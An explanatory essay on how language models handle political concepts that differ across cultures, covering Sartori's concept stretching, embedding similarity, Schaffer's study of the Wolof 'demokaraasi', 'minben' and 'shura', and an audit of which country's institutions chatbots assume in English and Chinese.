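# How language models represent political concepts that differ across cultures

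## Political concepts, and why training text rarely says how they correspond

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing. People use them to translate speeches, summarise public consultations, moderate posts and answer questions about government, often in dozens of languages. Political vocabulary makes these tasks harder because the meaning of a word such as "democracy", "constitution" or "left" depends partly on the institutions and history of the place where people use it. Research on this problem draws on computational linguistics and comparative politics, the branch of political science that compares countries.

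Dictionaries correctly translate the French word *libéral* as "liberal", but the translation can mislead. An American who reads that a French minister is *libéral* will probably picture someone on the left who wants more public spending, while French readers understand that the minister favours free markets and a smaller state.

### Three levels of adaptation

The American reader lacks part of the French political ontology. A *political ontology* is the set of institutions, categories and norms that a political community takes to exist, and the relations between them. In the French one, economic liberals are a category on the right, opposed to a long tradition of state direction of the economy.

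In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) distinguishes three levels at which a system can adapt political text to a new setting. Translation-level adaptation puts the text into another language without changing its content. Discourse-level adaptation follows local genres, rhetoric and conventions of politeness or indirectness. Ontology-level adaptation represents political concepts as people use them locally, including concepts that have no exact counterpart elsewhere.

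For example, a German press release might say, *Der Bundespräsident sieht sich außerstande, das Gesetz zu unterzeichnen*. At the translation level, this becomes "The Federal President finds himself unable to sign the act", which is accurate but could suggest to a foreign reader that the president is ill. At the discourse level, it becomes "The president has refused to sign the act", because the German wording is a formal way of announcing a refusal. An American reader would understand the refusal but mistake it for a veto. A US president can veto a bill simply because he or she dislikes it, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. On the prevailing view, the German president may refuse to sign an act only if he or she considers it unconstitutional, parliament cannot override the refusal by a vote, and the dispute can go to the Federal Constitutional Court.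 An ontology-level rendering has to convey some of this difference, with a short gloss or at least by avoiding the word "veto".

A *concept mapping* is an explicit statement of how a concept in one setting corresponds to concepts in another, whether fully, partly or not at all. *Bundespräsident* and "president" correspond partly, because both name a head of state but the two offices differ in their power over legislation. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications, makes a related distinction between basic concepts that cultures configure differently and concepts unique to one culture. The concept datasets it describes cover topics such as time expressions, recipes, metaphors and proverbs. Most are small because annotation is expensive, and most are used only for evaluation.

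Zaghouani ties the ontology level most closely to political legitimacy because it determines what a system treats as political evidence, a justification and a normal political order. Errors at this level are also harder to notice than clumsy wording, because a sentence like "the president vetoed the act" can contain one and still read well.

### Concept stretching and concept collapse

Political scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. By 1970 they were trying to compare the whole world using a vocabulary developed from Western experience, and the number of states had risen from about 80 in 1946 towards 150. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) complained that his colleagues had taken the easiest course by loosening their categories until the new cases fitted. He called this "conceptual stretching", and it is now also commonly called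 "concept stretching".

His argument uses a distinction from elementary logic. The *extension* of a word is the class of things to which it applies, and its *intension* is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. Suppose one concept requires a set of properties A and another requires only B, a subset of A. Anything that has all the properties in A also has those in B, so the second concept applies to everything the first does, and usually to much more. A scholar can therefore make a category cover more cases by requiring fewer properties, and a careful scholar will say which ones were dropped.

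Sartori describes this as a ladder of abstraction and borrows an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. French and English state employees, with all their national peculiarities, are at the bottom. "Civil service" covers both but still requires a modern state. "Administration" drops that requirement and keeps some features of bureaucracy. "Staff", at the top, applies even to societies that have no formal government. Each step up removes attributes so that the concept covers more cases, and the remaining attributes stay precise. Mair (2008) restates the rule, writing that scholars have to lighten concepts so that they can travel farther.

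Scholars stretch a concept when they apply its word to cases that lack some of its defining properties, while seeming to keep its full meaning. Sartori cites the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who warned that even "village" can mislead in this way, because Indian villages lack the minimum of cohesion that the word commonly implies. Elections can serve to legitimise a despot, whereas *free* elections, with real alternatives, open competition and honest counting, allow voters to choose and dismiss office holders. A dataset with one column for "elections" mixes the two. Sartori (1991), in *Comparing and Miscomparing*, later called such mixtures "cat-dogs", aggregates whose members have too little in common to support any general law. At the extreme, a category excludes nothing. Sartori's minimum requirement for a useful concept is that somebody can say what it is *not*, and the political scientists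 who explained everything by "groups" never said what a non-group would be.

He also denied that measurement could fix a bad category, because two things can have more or less of a property only if both belong to a class for which the property makes sense. This matters for language models because their internal comparisons are all matters of degree.

Zaghouani uses the term *concept collapse* for the corresponding error by a model, which treats concepts that look alike across settings as the same although they differ in institutions, norms or history. Zaghouani draws the parallel with Sartori and expects collapse to be most likely where a model relies on sources in a dominant language, because those sources anchor the meaning. The parallel is close but inexact, because a stretched category in political science tends to become vague, while a model that merges the *Bundespräsident* with the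 American president may describe in precise terms a veto and an override vote that Germany does not have. This makes the error easier to test for, since a specific false claim is easier to catch than a vague one.

### How a model acquires a concept

In basic training, a language model learns to predict text without being given a list of definitions. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is random at first. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that came next would have scored higher. Tokens that appear in similar surroundings call for similar predictions, so their embeddings become more similar. Modern models then use the surrounding passage to compute a further list for each occurrence of a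 word. "Liberal" starts with the same embedding in an article about French pension reform as in one about the US Senate, but the model computes a different list for it in each.

The same process can bring languages into line with one another. Names, figures, translated pages and mixed-language text give words in two languages partly shared surroundings, and their embeddings become similar. A program can then take a foreign word and search for its nearest neighbour in English. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. For two lists a and b it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

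cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A toy example with three invented numbers per institution shows where this can go wrong. The first number reflects how often an institution's name appears near talk of reviewing laws, the second near talk of running or vetting elections, and the third near talk of religious office. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and single entries seldom have a clear meaning.) In English, "supreme court" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), "electoral commission" is (0.1, 0.9, 0.0) and "synod", a church assembly, is (0.1, 0.0, 0.9). The task is to match two foreign institutions to these terms. Italy's *Corte costituzionale*, which reviews the constitutionality of laws, is (0.9, 0.2, 0.0). Iran's Guardian Council, whose clerics and lawyers check legislation against Islamic law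 and the constitution and vet candidates for office, is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). The similarities are as follows.

| | supreme court | electoral commission | synod |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corte costituzionale* | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Guardian Council | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The search returns "supreme court" both times. This is a reasonable answer for the Italian court, but for the Guardian Council it captures only one function out of three and scores only slightly higher than the next candidate. The search always returns a match, because any finite list of scores has a highest one. A programmer could add a cut-off of, say, 0.8, which would reject the second match, but its score of 0.70 still doesn't show which attributes are missing. Sartori's complaint about degrees applies here, because the score measures how closely two concepts match without first establishing in what respects.

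The nearest-neighbour example is only a limited guide to chatbots, which don't write by looking up the closest match. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so, like the lookup, it always produces some word. But it can keep writing and describe a body of clerics and lawyers in a full sentence, whereas the lookup returns one label. The difference was also still present in the Guardian Council's own numbers and was lost only at the matching step. Whether a model treats two concepts as the same therefore depends on whether its training gave it enough to tell them apart, and on whether it uses the distinction when it answers.

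### Why the text leaves the differences out

Zaghouani writes that concept mappings are "rarely explicit" in training data and does not go into the reasons. Some are easy to supply.

Translations equate political terms without explaining how they differ. The English version of a German news report has "federal president" wherever the original has *Bundespräsident*, and a note on the difference between the offices would interrupt the story. Many such pairs give a model good evidence that the two terms correspond but almost none about how they differ. Bilingual text is plentiful. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers draw on heavily for training data. In August 2026, 25.0% of its pages with at least 500 characters of text contained English together with another language. That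 figure covers any page that mixes languages, so it doesn't show how many are translations.

Writers also leave out what their readers already know. A Tehran newspaper can report that the Guardian Council has rejected a candidate without explaining the Council, just as a Washington newspaper can report a veto without explaining the override vote. The omitted background is often what distinguishes the institution from foreign institutions with the same name. Foreign correspondents do explain local institutions, but usually in half a sentence. These omissions affect much political text because so much of it is news. *Infini-News* (2026) contains 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, of which about 507 million (37%) are in English.

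The people who explain at length how political concepts correspond are mostly comparative scholars, lawyers and encyclopedia editors, and they produce little text compared with the rest of the web. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) audits training corpora, including a Wikipedia corpus of 4.3 billion tokens and Falcon RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages with 600 billion. The Wikipedia corpus is less than 1% the size of that one web corpus, and only a small part of an encyclopedia compares political institutions. Developers can repeat good sources during training, so Wikipedia's effective share may be higher than its token count suggests.

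English also dominates the training text. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents and identified the language of each. They also estimated the mix of languages in the training data of several openly available models by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages.

| Share of text, % | Common Crawl sample | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 |
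|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0 | 92.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| Russian | 9.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| German | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| French | 5.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Spanish | 5.1 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Chinese | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 22.8 |

The model columns are less precise than their decimals suggest. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose maker published its language mix, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. That supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. The models are also small and older. Still, the gap between 43% and 73%, the lowest of the three English estimates, is probably too wide for imprecision alone to explain.

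Counts of the languages in Common Crawl vary with the method. Visokay and colleagues found that 35.9% of pages were only in English and 37.3% had no English, with pages that mix English and other languages making up most of the rest. English seems to make up a larger share of the archive than of the web. OBDILCI, which studies linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages, Chinese for 19% and Arabic for under 4%. Common Crawl acknowledges that it overrepresents English and has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses since December 2024. The share of English therefore increases twice, when the crawler collects pages and when developers choose what to train on. As a result, training text describes many foreign institutions mainly in English and uses English words for them.

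English text also comes from more than one political setting. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words, and found the American ones more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 later-stage training datasets that they examined. In the later-stage datasets, 76% of the matches were American. This is only indirect evidence about political concepts, because a text that spells "labor" without a *u* may still describe the British parliament accurately. But the pattern suggests that when texts leave institutions unexplained, those institutions are most likely to be American.

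Machine-written text may reinforce this. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited, including 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages without English. If a model writes an article that merges two concepts and the article goes online, a later model may train on it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with political terms.

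### Whether usage is enough

Models may still represent political concepts correctly even if their training text rarely states how those concepts correspond. People learn most of their vocabulary without definitions, and an American who reads French newspapers for a year will work out what *libéral* means there. A model reads far more than that. French articles use the word alongside tax cuts and deregulation, while American articles use "liberal" alongside the Democratic Party, which gives a model many chances to learn the difference from context.

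Takase and Honda offer some support for this view. They tested models on questions about Japanese culture and found that scores rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text, rather than with total computation. Further training on 210 billion Japanese tokens raised one version of Llama 3.1 from 30.7 to 58.3 on one Japanese question set and from 27.5 to 65.5 on another. The model evidently learned a lot about Japan from ordinary text, without anyone writing out how Japanese concepts correspond to English ones. A version of Qwen 2.5 that received only 18 billion further Japanese tokens barely improved, and its scores fell slightly on two of the three tests.

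If learning from usage requires a large amount of text, it will work best for languages that already have plenty. Scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of training text, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the text, and many languages have no more text to add. The trend is also loose, with training on Japanese accounting for a little over half of the variation in scores. The questions test knowledge about Japan, so a model could answer them all and still treat a Japanese party label as equivalent to its English translation.

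Standard tests might not reveal such a mistake. Takase and Honda point out that developers of multilingual benchmarks commonly write the questions in English and translate them, which carries English-language concepts into every version. A model that treats a foreign concept as the same as the English one could do well on a test built on the same assumption.

Zaghouani's central claim therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis. The paper argues that models commonly excel at translation, can sometimes imitate local discourse and are "far less reliable" at the ontology level, but it does not measure any of this. Zaghouani describes the work as primarily conceptual, and its evaluation matrix, a scheme for testing models, comes with a worked illustration but no results. Its best examples of concepts that do not correspond, the Wolof *demokaraasi* and the Arabic *shura*, come from scholarship on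 how people use the words, not on how models represent them.

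## What "democracy" means in Senegal and "consultation" in Arabic

The evidence on *demokaraasi* comes mainly from Frederic Schaffer, an American political scientist who learned Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language. In lessons, he and his tutor listened to cassettes of Senegalese political rallies. Schaffer noticed that the speakers' *demokaraasi*, a loan from the French *démocratie*, only roughly matched what he meant by "democracy". He followed this up with fieldwork, which became *Democracy in Translation* (1998). Senegal was a good place to study the word's meaning because it has held elections since the mid-nineteenth century, so its people had long had something to apply the word to.

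### Interviewing people about a word

Schaffer explains his method in a chapter of Yanow and Schwartz-Shea's *Interpretation and Method* (2013). He interviewed 100 people from around the country, chosen to fill quotas for different kinds of speaker. He also held twenty interviews with government and opposition leaders, and studied newspapers, conferences and radio debates. He asked ordinary people whether there was *demokaraasi* in Senegal today, whether it was good or bad, and whether any country lacked it. People have to apply the word to answer such questions, which reveals their standards for using it. He left "What is it?" until last, because people who have just given a definition tend to make their later answers fit it. He then drew the different uses as overlapping circles. He recommends checking the result by making up new examples and asking other speakers whether they sound right.

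The approach comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning is its use and that the uses may have no common core. Board games, card games and a child's ball game resemble one another in various ways, but no single feature makes them all games. Sartori's rule for concepts, by contrast, starts from a fixed set of properties.

A peanut farmer in the village of Ngabu compared *demokaraasi* to roofing a hut. A man can weave the thatch alone on the ground, but he needs his neighbours to help lift it. Several people compared *demokaraasi* to a mother of twins, who according to a proverb should lie on her back so that both can nurse equally. Schaffer explained in the interview *Democracy (and Science) in Translation* (Garškaitė 2020) that the proverb means it doesn't matter how a government reaches a decision if it shares things out fairly. Another man thought Senegal had *demokaraasi*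 because everybody agreed and was content.

These meanings affected how people voted. For many villagers, voting was an act of solidarity, like helping with a roof. They cared less about a candidate's record than about staying on good terms with neighbours whose help they might need in a crisis. Some also saw a vote as fair return for a grain silo or an irrigation system. Schaffer concludes that elections did little to hold politicians to account. An observer who looked only for free elections and changes of government would decide that these voters were bad at democracy. Schaffer likens this to judging checkers players by the rules of chess.

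Schaffer's interviewees used *demokaraasi* for elections, voting and competition between parties, as well as for solidarity and collective security. Zaghouani therefore overstates the contrast when summarising the study as showing that the word stresses solidarity and collective security rather than individual choice among competing candidates. Doorenspleet (1999), who reviewed Schaffer's book for *Acta Politica*, thinks it contains more evidence for a universal concept of democracy than he admits. She also objects that he compares what ordinary Senegalese say with what Western theorists such as Robert Dahl and Joseph Schumpeter wrote. Ordinary Americans, if asked, might mention economic welfare too.

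This seems right, and Schaffer's later work only partly answers it. Doorenspleet had asked for a similar study in a second country, and Schaffer and two assistants carried out 139 interviews in a poor part of Quezon City in the Philippines. A rag maker there said of a child who asks his parents' permission to marry, "this is demokrasya". So Senegal isn't the only place where a borrowed word has picked up local senses. But the interviews don't show how far ordinary English speakers differ from the theorists.

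### What a yes-or-no label loses

A developer who wants to record whether *demokaraasi* and "democracy" are equivalent could list the attributes of each and count how many they share. The illustrative list below uses "democracy" roughly as American political scientists do and *demokaraasi* roughly as Schaffer's interviewees did. Another scholar would draw it up differently.

| Attribute | "Democracy" | *Demokaraasi* |
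|---|---|---|
| Elections | yes | yes |
| Several parties | yes | yes |
| Individual choice between candidates | yes | no |
| Holding officials to account | yes | no |
| Civil liberties | yes | no |
| Consensus | no | yes |
| Mutual help | no | yes |
| Fair shares for everyone | no | yes |

A common measure of overlap divides the number of shared attributes by the number that appear in either list. With D for the attributes of "democracy" and K for those of *demokaraasi*, it is

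|D ∩ K| / |D ∪ K| = 2 / 8 = 0.25

If Doorenspleet is right that ordinary Americans also expect a democracy to look after people's welfare, "fair shares" belongs in both lists and the overlap rises to 3/8, or about 0.38. Because one disputed attribute raises the score by half, the exact score means little, and the list of attributes is more useful.

A yes-or-no label for whether *demokaraasi* is equivalent to "democracy" doesn't record which parts of their meanings match. Suppose a Wolof speaker says that *demokaraasi* is strong in her village because everyone agreed to back the party that had built the silo. If the developer has labelled the terms equivalent, a program may report that the village had a free choice between candidates and held its politicians to account, though she said neither. If the developer has labelled them not equivalent, the program has no reason to connect her remark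 with elections, although she is talking about one. To avoid both errors, a concept mapping must mark the terms as partly equivalent and specify which parts match.

Even the full list combines the several uses of *demokaraasi* that Schaffer found. The farmer's example of the roof involves only mutual help, so the word there has no overlap with "democracy", but in a radio report on rival parties the overlap may be almost complete. A model would have to work out from the passage which sense the speaker means. Modern models can in principle do this, but they need examples, and Senegal's press is mostly in French, while many of Schaffer's interviewees spoke little or no French. Schaffer also found that the political elite used *démocratie* mainly for the electoral process and *demokaraasi* for bringing opinions into harmony. A model that learned about Senegalese politics from French-language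 newspapers would therefore be trained mostly on the electoral sense.

### What surveys find, and what they ask

Surveys reach far more people than Schaffer could. Cheeseman and Sishuwa (2021), in *African Studies Keyword*, use them to argue against the idea that Africans understand democracy in a wholly different way. They rely mainly on Afrobarometer, which runs nationally representative surveys across the continent. When it asked people in the early 2000s to define democracy in their own words, 28% mentioned civil liberties, 20% government of the people, 9% voting and elections, and 8% political rights.

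The answers are different when interviewers read out a list. Then 90% agreed that basic necessities such as food, water and shelter were important for a country to count as a democracy. The figures were 88% for equal access to education, 86% for jobs for everyone and 73% for a small income gap. But 76% also thought the freedom to criticise the government was important or essential. When prompted, people seem to add economic goods to their idea of democracy without dropping the liberties.

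The surveys of 2016 to 2018 had similar results. About three-quarters of respondents wanted to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections, and almost 65% wanted many parties. Only 34% thought it more important for a government to get things done than to be accountable. Cheeseman and Sishuwa call this pattern "consensual democracy", by which they mean firm support for elections and accountability combined with concern for unity and stability. The concern for unity is close to what Schaffer heard in Senegal. The support for accountability is harder to reconcile with his account, although people can want accountable politicians and still vote with their neighbours.

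Afrobarometer keeps the English word "democracy" even when it translates the rest of the questionnaire, so that everyone answers about the same thing. This makes countries easier to compare, but respondents are then defining a foreign word. They may well give it a foreign definition, and their answers are weak evidence of what *demokaraasi* means in a Wolof conversation.

Schaffer also objects that short answers hide too much. In the Philippine data of the Asian Barometer, a similar project, he found that researchers often took *kalayaan*, roughly "freedom", to mean civil liberties. One man his team interviewed in Quezon City, whom he calls Juan de la Cruz, also connected *demokrasya* with *kalayaan*. A coder who saw only that word would probably have classed him as a liberal. In the full interview, he complained that free speech lets politicians drag their opponents' grandparents into a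 campaign, called *demokrasya* "an ideology of Satan" and said life had been better under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Yet he also insisted that a candidate who loses must accept the count, and that ignoring people's votes takes away their freedom. The interview revealed an ordinary belief in fair elections as well as differences that a survey would have missed.

So the surveys and the interviews conflict less than they appear to. For many Africans, democracy includes elections and liberties, and at least in Senegal it also includes consensus, mutual help and fair shares. Schaffer's sample is too small to show how common each sense is, and Afrobarometer's question can't be used to measure this for words it doesn't use.

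### *Minben*, or government for the people

Some conceptions of democracy leave out elections. The Chinese idea of *minben*, "the people as the root" of the state, goes back to a line in the ancient *Book of Documents*. The philosopher Mencius ranked the people above the ruler. On this view, the people don't choose their ruler, but he must secure their livelihood and attend to their grievances, or he loses the right to rule.

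Tianjian Shi and Jie Lu, in *The Shadow of Confucianism* (2010), used Asian Barometer surveys to argue that many people in mainland China understand *minzhu*, the modern Chinese word for democracy, to mean roughly that leaders care about the people and take their views into account, whether or not anyone can vote those leaders out. This is a more serious problem for a model than *demokaraasi*, because a Chinese respondent and an American one can both say they want democracy while disagreeing about whether it requires competitive elections.

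Later Asian Barometer surveys tested such ideas by making people choose. One question asks which of four things is most essential to democracy: a narrower gap between rich and poor, free and fair elections, a government that doesn't waste public money, or freedom to express political views. Across East Asia, answers to such questions have leaned towards equality and good government, in democracies as well as in China, so *minben* alone probably doesn't explain the Chinese answers. The questions also record only people's first choice, and someone who chooses avoiding waste may still think a country needs elections to be a democracy. People in China have also learned the word partly from state media, so their answers can't isolate the influence of Mencius.

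### Different meanings or different scales

Ratings are also hard to interpret. If Chinese respondents rate their own country as fairly democratic, they may mean something different by democracy, or they may mean the same thing and rate more generously. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) sets out a method, called *anchoring vignettes*, meant to distinguish these explanations. Respondents rate their own situation and then several invented cases on the same scale. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings of these cases should reflect how they use the scale. King and colleagues tried this with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each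 person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes.

The simplest correction replaces a person's rating y with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. If there are two vignettes, rated z₁ and z₂ with z₁ lower, the corrected score C is

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- 4 if y = z₂
- 5 if y > z₂

Two invented respondents, Amina and Joseph, each rate how democratic their own country is on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rate a "fearful" country, which holds elections but where people are afraid to vote for the opposition, and a "free" country with many parties and open debate.

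| | Own country | Fearful country | Free country | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 7 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Joseph | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Amina gives her country a higher raw score than Joseph gives his, but only because she grades more generously. She places hers below a country where voters are afraid, while Joseph places his above it.

In a third invented country, unelected rulers share out food and jobs evenly. Amina and Joseph both rate it below the free country. Grace, a third respondent, rates it 9 and the free country 6. More generous scoring can't explain this difference, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the things on it. Grace probably has a different idea of democracy, perhaps one close to *minben* or to the proverb about the twins.

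King and colleagues' correction doesn't work for Grace. It assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes, and that everyone understands the vignettes as varying along the same dimension. The second assumption is in dispute for "democracy". Reversed rankings can show that it fails, but only if the vignettes set one conception of democracy against another. In *Anchoring the "D-Word" in Africa* (2010), Michael Bratton gave Afrobarometer respondents vignettes about invented countries that differ in their elections, parties and freedom of speech. These vignettes are a good way to find out who grades generously, but none makes people choose between fair shares and free elections, so they could miss someone like Grace.

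### *Shura* and the question of who decides

The usual English translation of *shura* is "consultation". The word's authority comes from the Qur'an, where one verse (3:159) tells the Prophet to consult his followers and another (42:38) praises people who settle their affairs by consulting one another. *Shura as an Elective Institution*, by the historian Patricia Crone, distinguishes two meanings. The broader one is a procedure in which people in charge of government reach a decision, usually with a ruler asking subordinates and occasionally among peers. The narrower one, normal in sources about the first caliphs and the Umayyad dynasty that followed them, is a meeting to decide who should rule.

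Consultation can also be worthwhile when it cannot change the decision. The medieval jurist al-Tartushi gave the example of Abraham, who asked his son's opinion about the sacrifice although God's command left nothing to discuss. Al-Tartushi took Abraham's question as a sign of his moral refinement.

The community has a say through the "people of consultation", whom a ruler is supposed to ask. Renovatio's *What Is the Place of Democracy in Islam* explains that where rulers act on their own authority, they must consult, and their decisions are justified only if they plausibly serve the public interest. Writers disagree about whether these people should be religious scholars, local notables or elected members of parliament.

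Muslim thinkers also disagree about whether the result of *shura* binds the ruler. The political scientist Muqtedar Khan thinks scholars have no decisive answer, and he cites a precedent on each side. Before the treaty of Hudaybiyya, the Prophet consulted his companions and then followed his own judgement. When a Meccan army approached Medina, he gave way to companions who wanted to march out and meet it. Those who think *shura* is only advice can also point to the rest of verse 3:159, which tells the Prophet to put his trust in God once he himself has decided. An essay from the Islamic Human Rights Commission calls this camp "conservatives" and contrasts them with "reformists" such as Muhammad al-Ghazali and Muhammad Imara, who describe *shura* as Islam's own democracy. Ahmad al-Raysuni's *Al-Shura* (2011) discusses the dispute at length and looks for common ground between *shura* and democracy.

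People can see *shura* as a limit on rulers without being liberal democrats. Hasan al-Banna, who founded the Muslim Brotherhood, read the two verses as obliging a ruler to respect the people's will and accept their supervision. According to a summary on New Age Islam, he also wanted political parties to disband because they divided the nation. *Islamic Shura, Democracy, and Online Fatwas* (2011) examined rulings for believers seeking religious guidance on four websites and found that some treated elections as an expression of *shura*, while others treated *shura* as a perfect form of government in its own right.

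*Shura* resembles "deliberation" in Western democratic theory because both involve talking before deciding, but it isn't an exact equivalent. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate when it results from inclusive public discussion in which people exchange reasons. Khan lists three differences between *shura* and democracy: citizens can amend a constitution but not the Qur'an, democratic decisions are binding while *shura* is not, and the ruler initiates *shura*.

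Two of these contrasts are less sharp than they look. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would touch human dignity or abolish democracy, and most citizens' assemblies, a favourite institution of deliberative democrats, only give advice. The claim that *shura* doesn't bind is also one side's answer in a dispute that Khan himself calls unsettled. The source of the obligation is a more dependable difference. In *shura*, a ruler has to consult because God commanded it, whereas deliberative theory derives the duty from what citizens owe one another as equals. Arguments about how to conduct *shura* are therefore largely about scripture and the Prophet's example.

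### How a classifier could misread an argument from *shura*

A stance classifier is a program that labels a text as for, against or neutral towards a proposal. Researchers use these programs to measure opinion in collections too large to read. Zaghouani predicts that a classifier trained on English parliamentary debates would often misread arguments from *shura*. The paper doesn't explain how, but an invented example shows one way it could happen.

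Suppose the proposal is that parliament should be able to overrule the president, and an Arabic commentator writes, "The president must practise *shura*, for God has commanded it. A ruler who scorns the counsel of the learned betrays his trust. When he has heard them, let him decide and rely on God." The writer wants the president to listen to advice and then make the final decision himself, so the correct label is "against".

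The classifier was trained on speeches in which members who demand that a minister consult often want to restrain the government, so it treats "must consult" as a sign of support for stronger parliamentary control. It processes Arabic through a multilingual model whose embeddings place *shura* near "consultation", which makes the text resemble a forceful demand for consultation with a stern warning to the ruler. A reader who recognises verse 3:159 would classify the text by its last sentence. That sentence resembles nothing in the training speeches and has little effect on the output, so the classifier labels the text "for".

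The program could also miss support for the proposal. Another commentator might write that the president has no more right to ignore parliament than the Prophet claimed when he marched out of Medina. This is an argument for the proposal, but a program trained on text that never uses a seventh-century battle as a constitutional precedent may treat it as a historical aside and label it "neutral". An analyst who added up many labels with both kinds of error would find too much support for parliamentary control among conservatives and too little among reformists. The total might still look about right, because the errors partly cancel.

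All this is a prediction, since Zaghouani reports no experiment with *shura*. Zaghouani cites a corpus called MARASTA as confirming that annotation categories made for one political culture do not transfer reliably to others, even within Arabic. MARASTA, which Anis Charfi and colleagues including Zaghouani published in 2024, contains sentences on controversial topics from four regions of the Arab world, partly in standard Arabic and partly in local dialects. Annotators labelled each sentence as for, against or neutral. Charfi and colleagues trained classifiers on the result but did not test whether labels made for one political setting fail in another, so the corpus can't confirm the claim. They used the same three labels in every region, which gives no sign that the labels failed in any of them, though it doesn't show that the labels mean the same thing everywhere.

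Researchers could test this properly with fairly modest resources. They could collect pairs of Arabic passages that discuss *shura* in similar words but disagree about whether it binds the ruler, have readers who know the debate label them, and see whether a model can tell them apart. The test should include large chatbots as well as classifiers trained on parliamentary speeches. A chatbot's training data probably includes a good deal about the dispute, so it might do much better than Zaghouani predicts.

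## Which country's institutions a chatbot assumes

Unlike a question about *shura*, most questions about government don't show which tradition the user has in mind. People who ask how to file a tax return, who pays for hospitals, whether the constitution protects free speech or where to complain about a public agency often leave out the country because it is obvious to them. A chatbot has to settle on a country before it can give a specific answer. Its *jurisdictional default* is the country whose laws and institutions it assumes when the user hasn't named one.

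Suppose a nurse from Chengdu who works in San Francisco asks a chatbot how to file taxes. If she writes in English, it may describe the Internal Revenue Service and the 15 April deadline. If she writes in Chinese, it may describe China's annual tax settlement, which runs from 1 March to 30 June. Each answer is correct for its country, but if she relied on the second, she could file her American return more than ten weeks late.

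### An audit in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models prompts on 60 topics, including tax filing. Four models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). The prompts are short phrases such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", "The public healthcare system and how it is funded" and "Complaint mechanisms for public services". Others concern the courts, pensions, schools, trade unions, data protection and pollution. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese.

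Each model answered every prompt under three conditions. One added no further instruction. The other two added a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer. One system prompt was to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and the other was to give only the single best answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

A bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country it mainly relied on, without seeing which model had written it. An answer about American tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service counts as "US". One that compares American and Chinese brackets counts as "multiple", and one that says most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counts as "generic". Other labels cover China, any other single jurisdiction, and refusals and off-topic answers. A second coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 83% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects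 for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.78.

The table combines all seven models.

| Jurisdiction assumed, % of answers | English, no instruction | Chinese, no instruction | English, single answer | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| China | 3.6 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 53.3 |
| Another single one | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
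| Several | 46.2 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None in particular | 25.5 | 35.5 | 8.3 | 42.9 |

Under all three conditions, every model assumed China more often in Chinese and the United States more often in English. The developer's nationality mattered much less. The Chinese models described the American system in 81% of cases when they had to give a single answer in English, compared with 70% for the American models. The strength of the default varied between models. Across all conditions, Gemini 3 Flash assumed the United States in 54% of its English answers and GPT-5.4 in only 25%.

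Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure to commit makes models settle on one country, but this happens mainly in English. The single-answer instruction raised the share of answers about one jurisdiction from 28% to 91% in English, but only from 52% to 57% in Chinese. Without the instruction, models usually answered English prompts by comparing countries or staying general, while half of their Chinese answers already assumed China. In ordinary use, then, the nurse is more likely to get an answer about a single country if she writes in Chinese.

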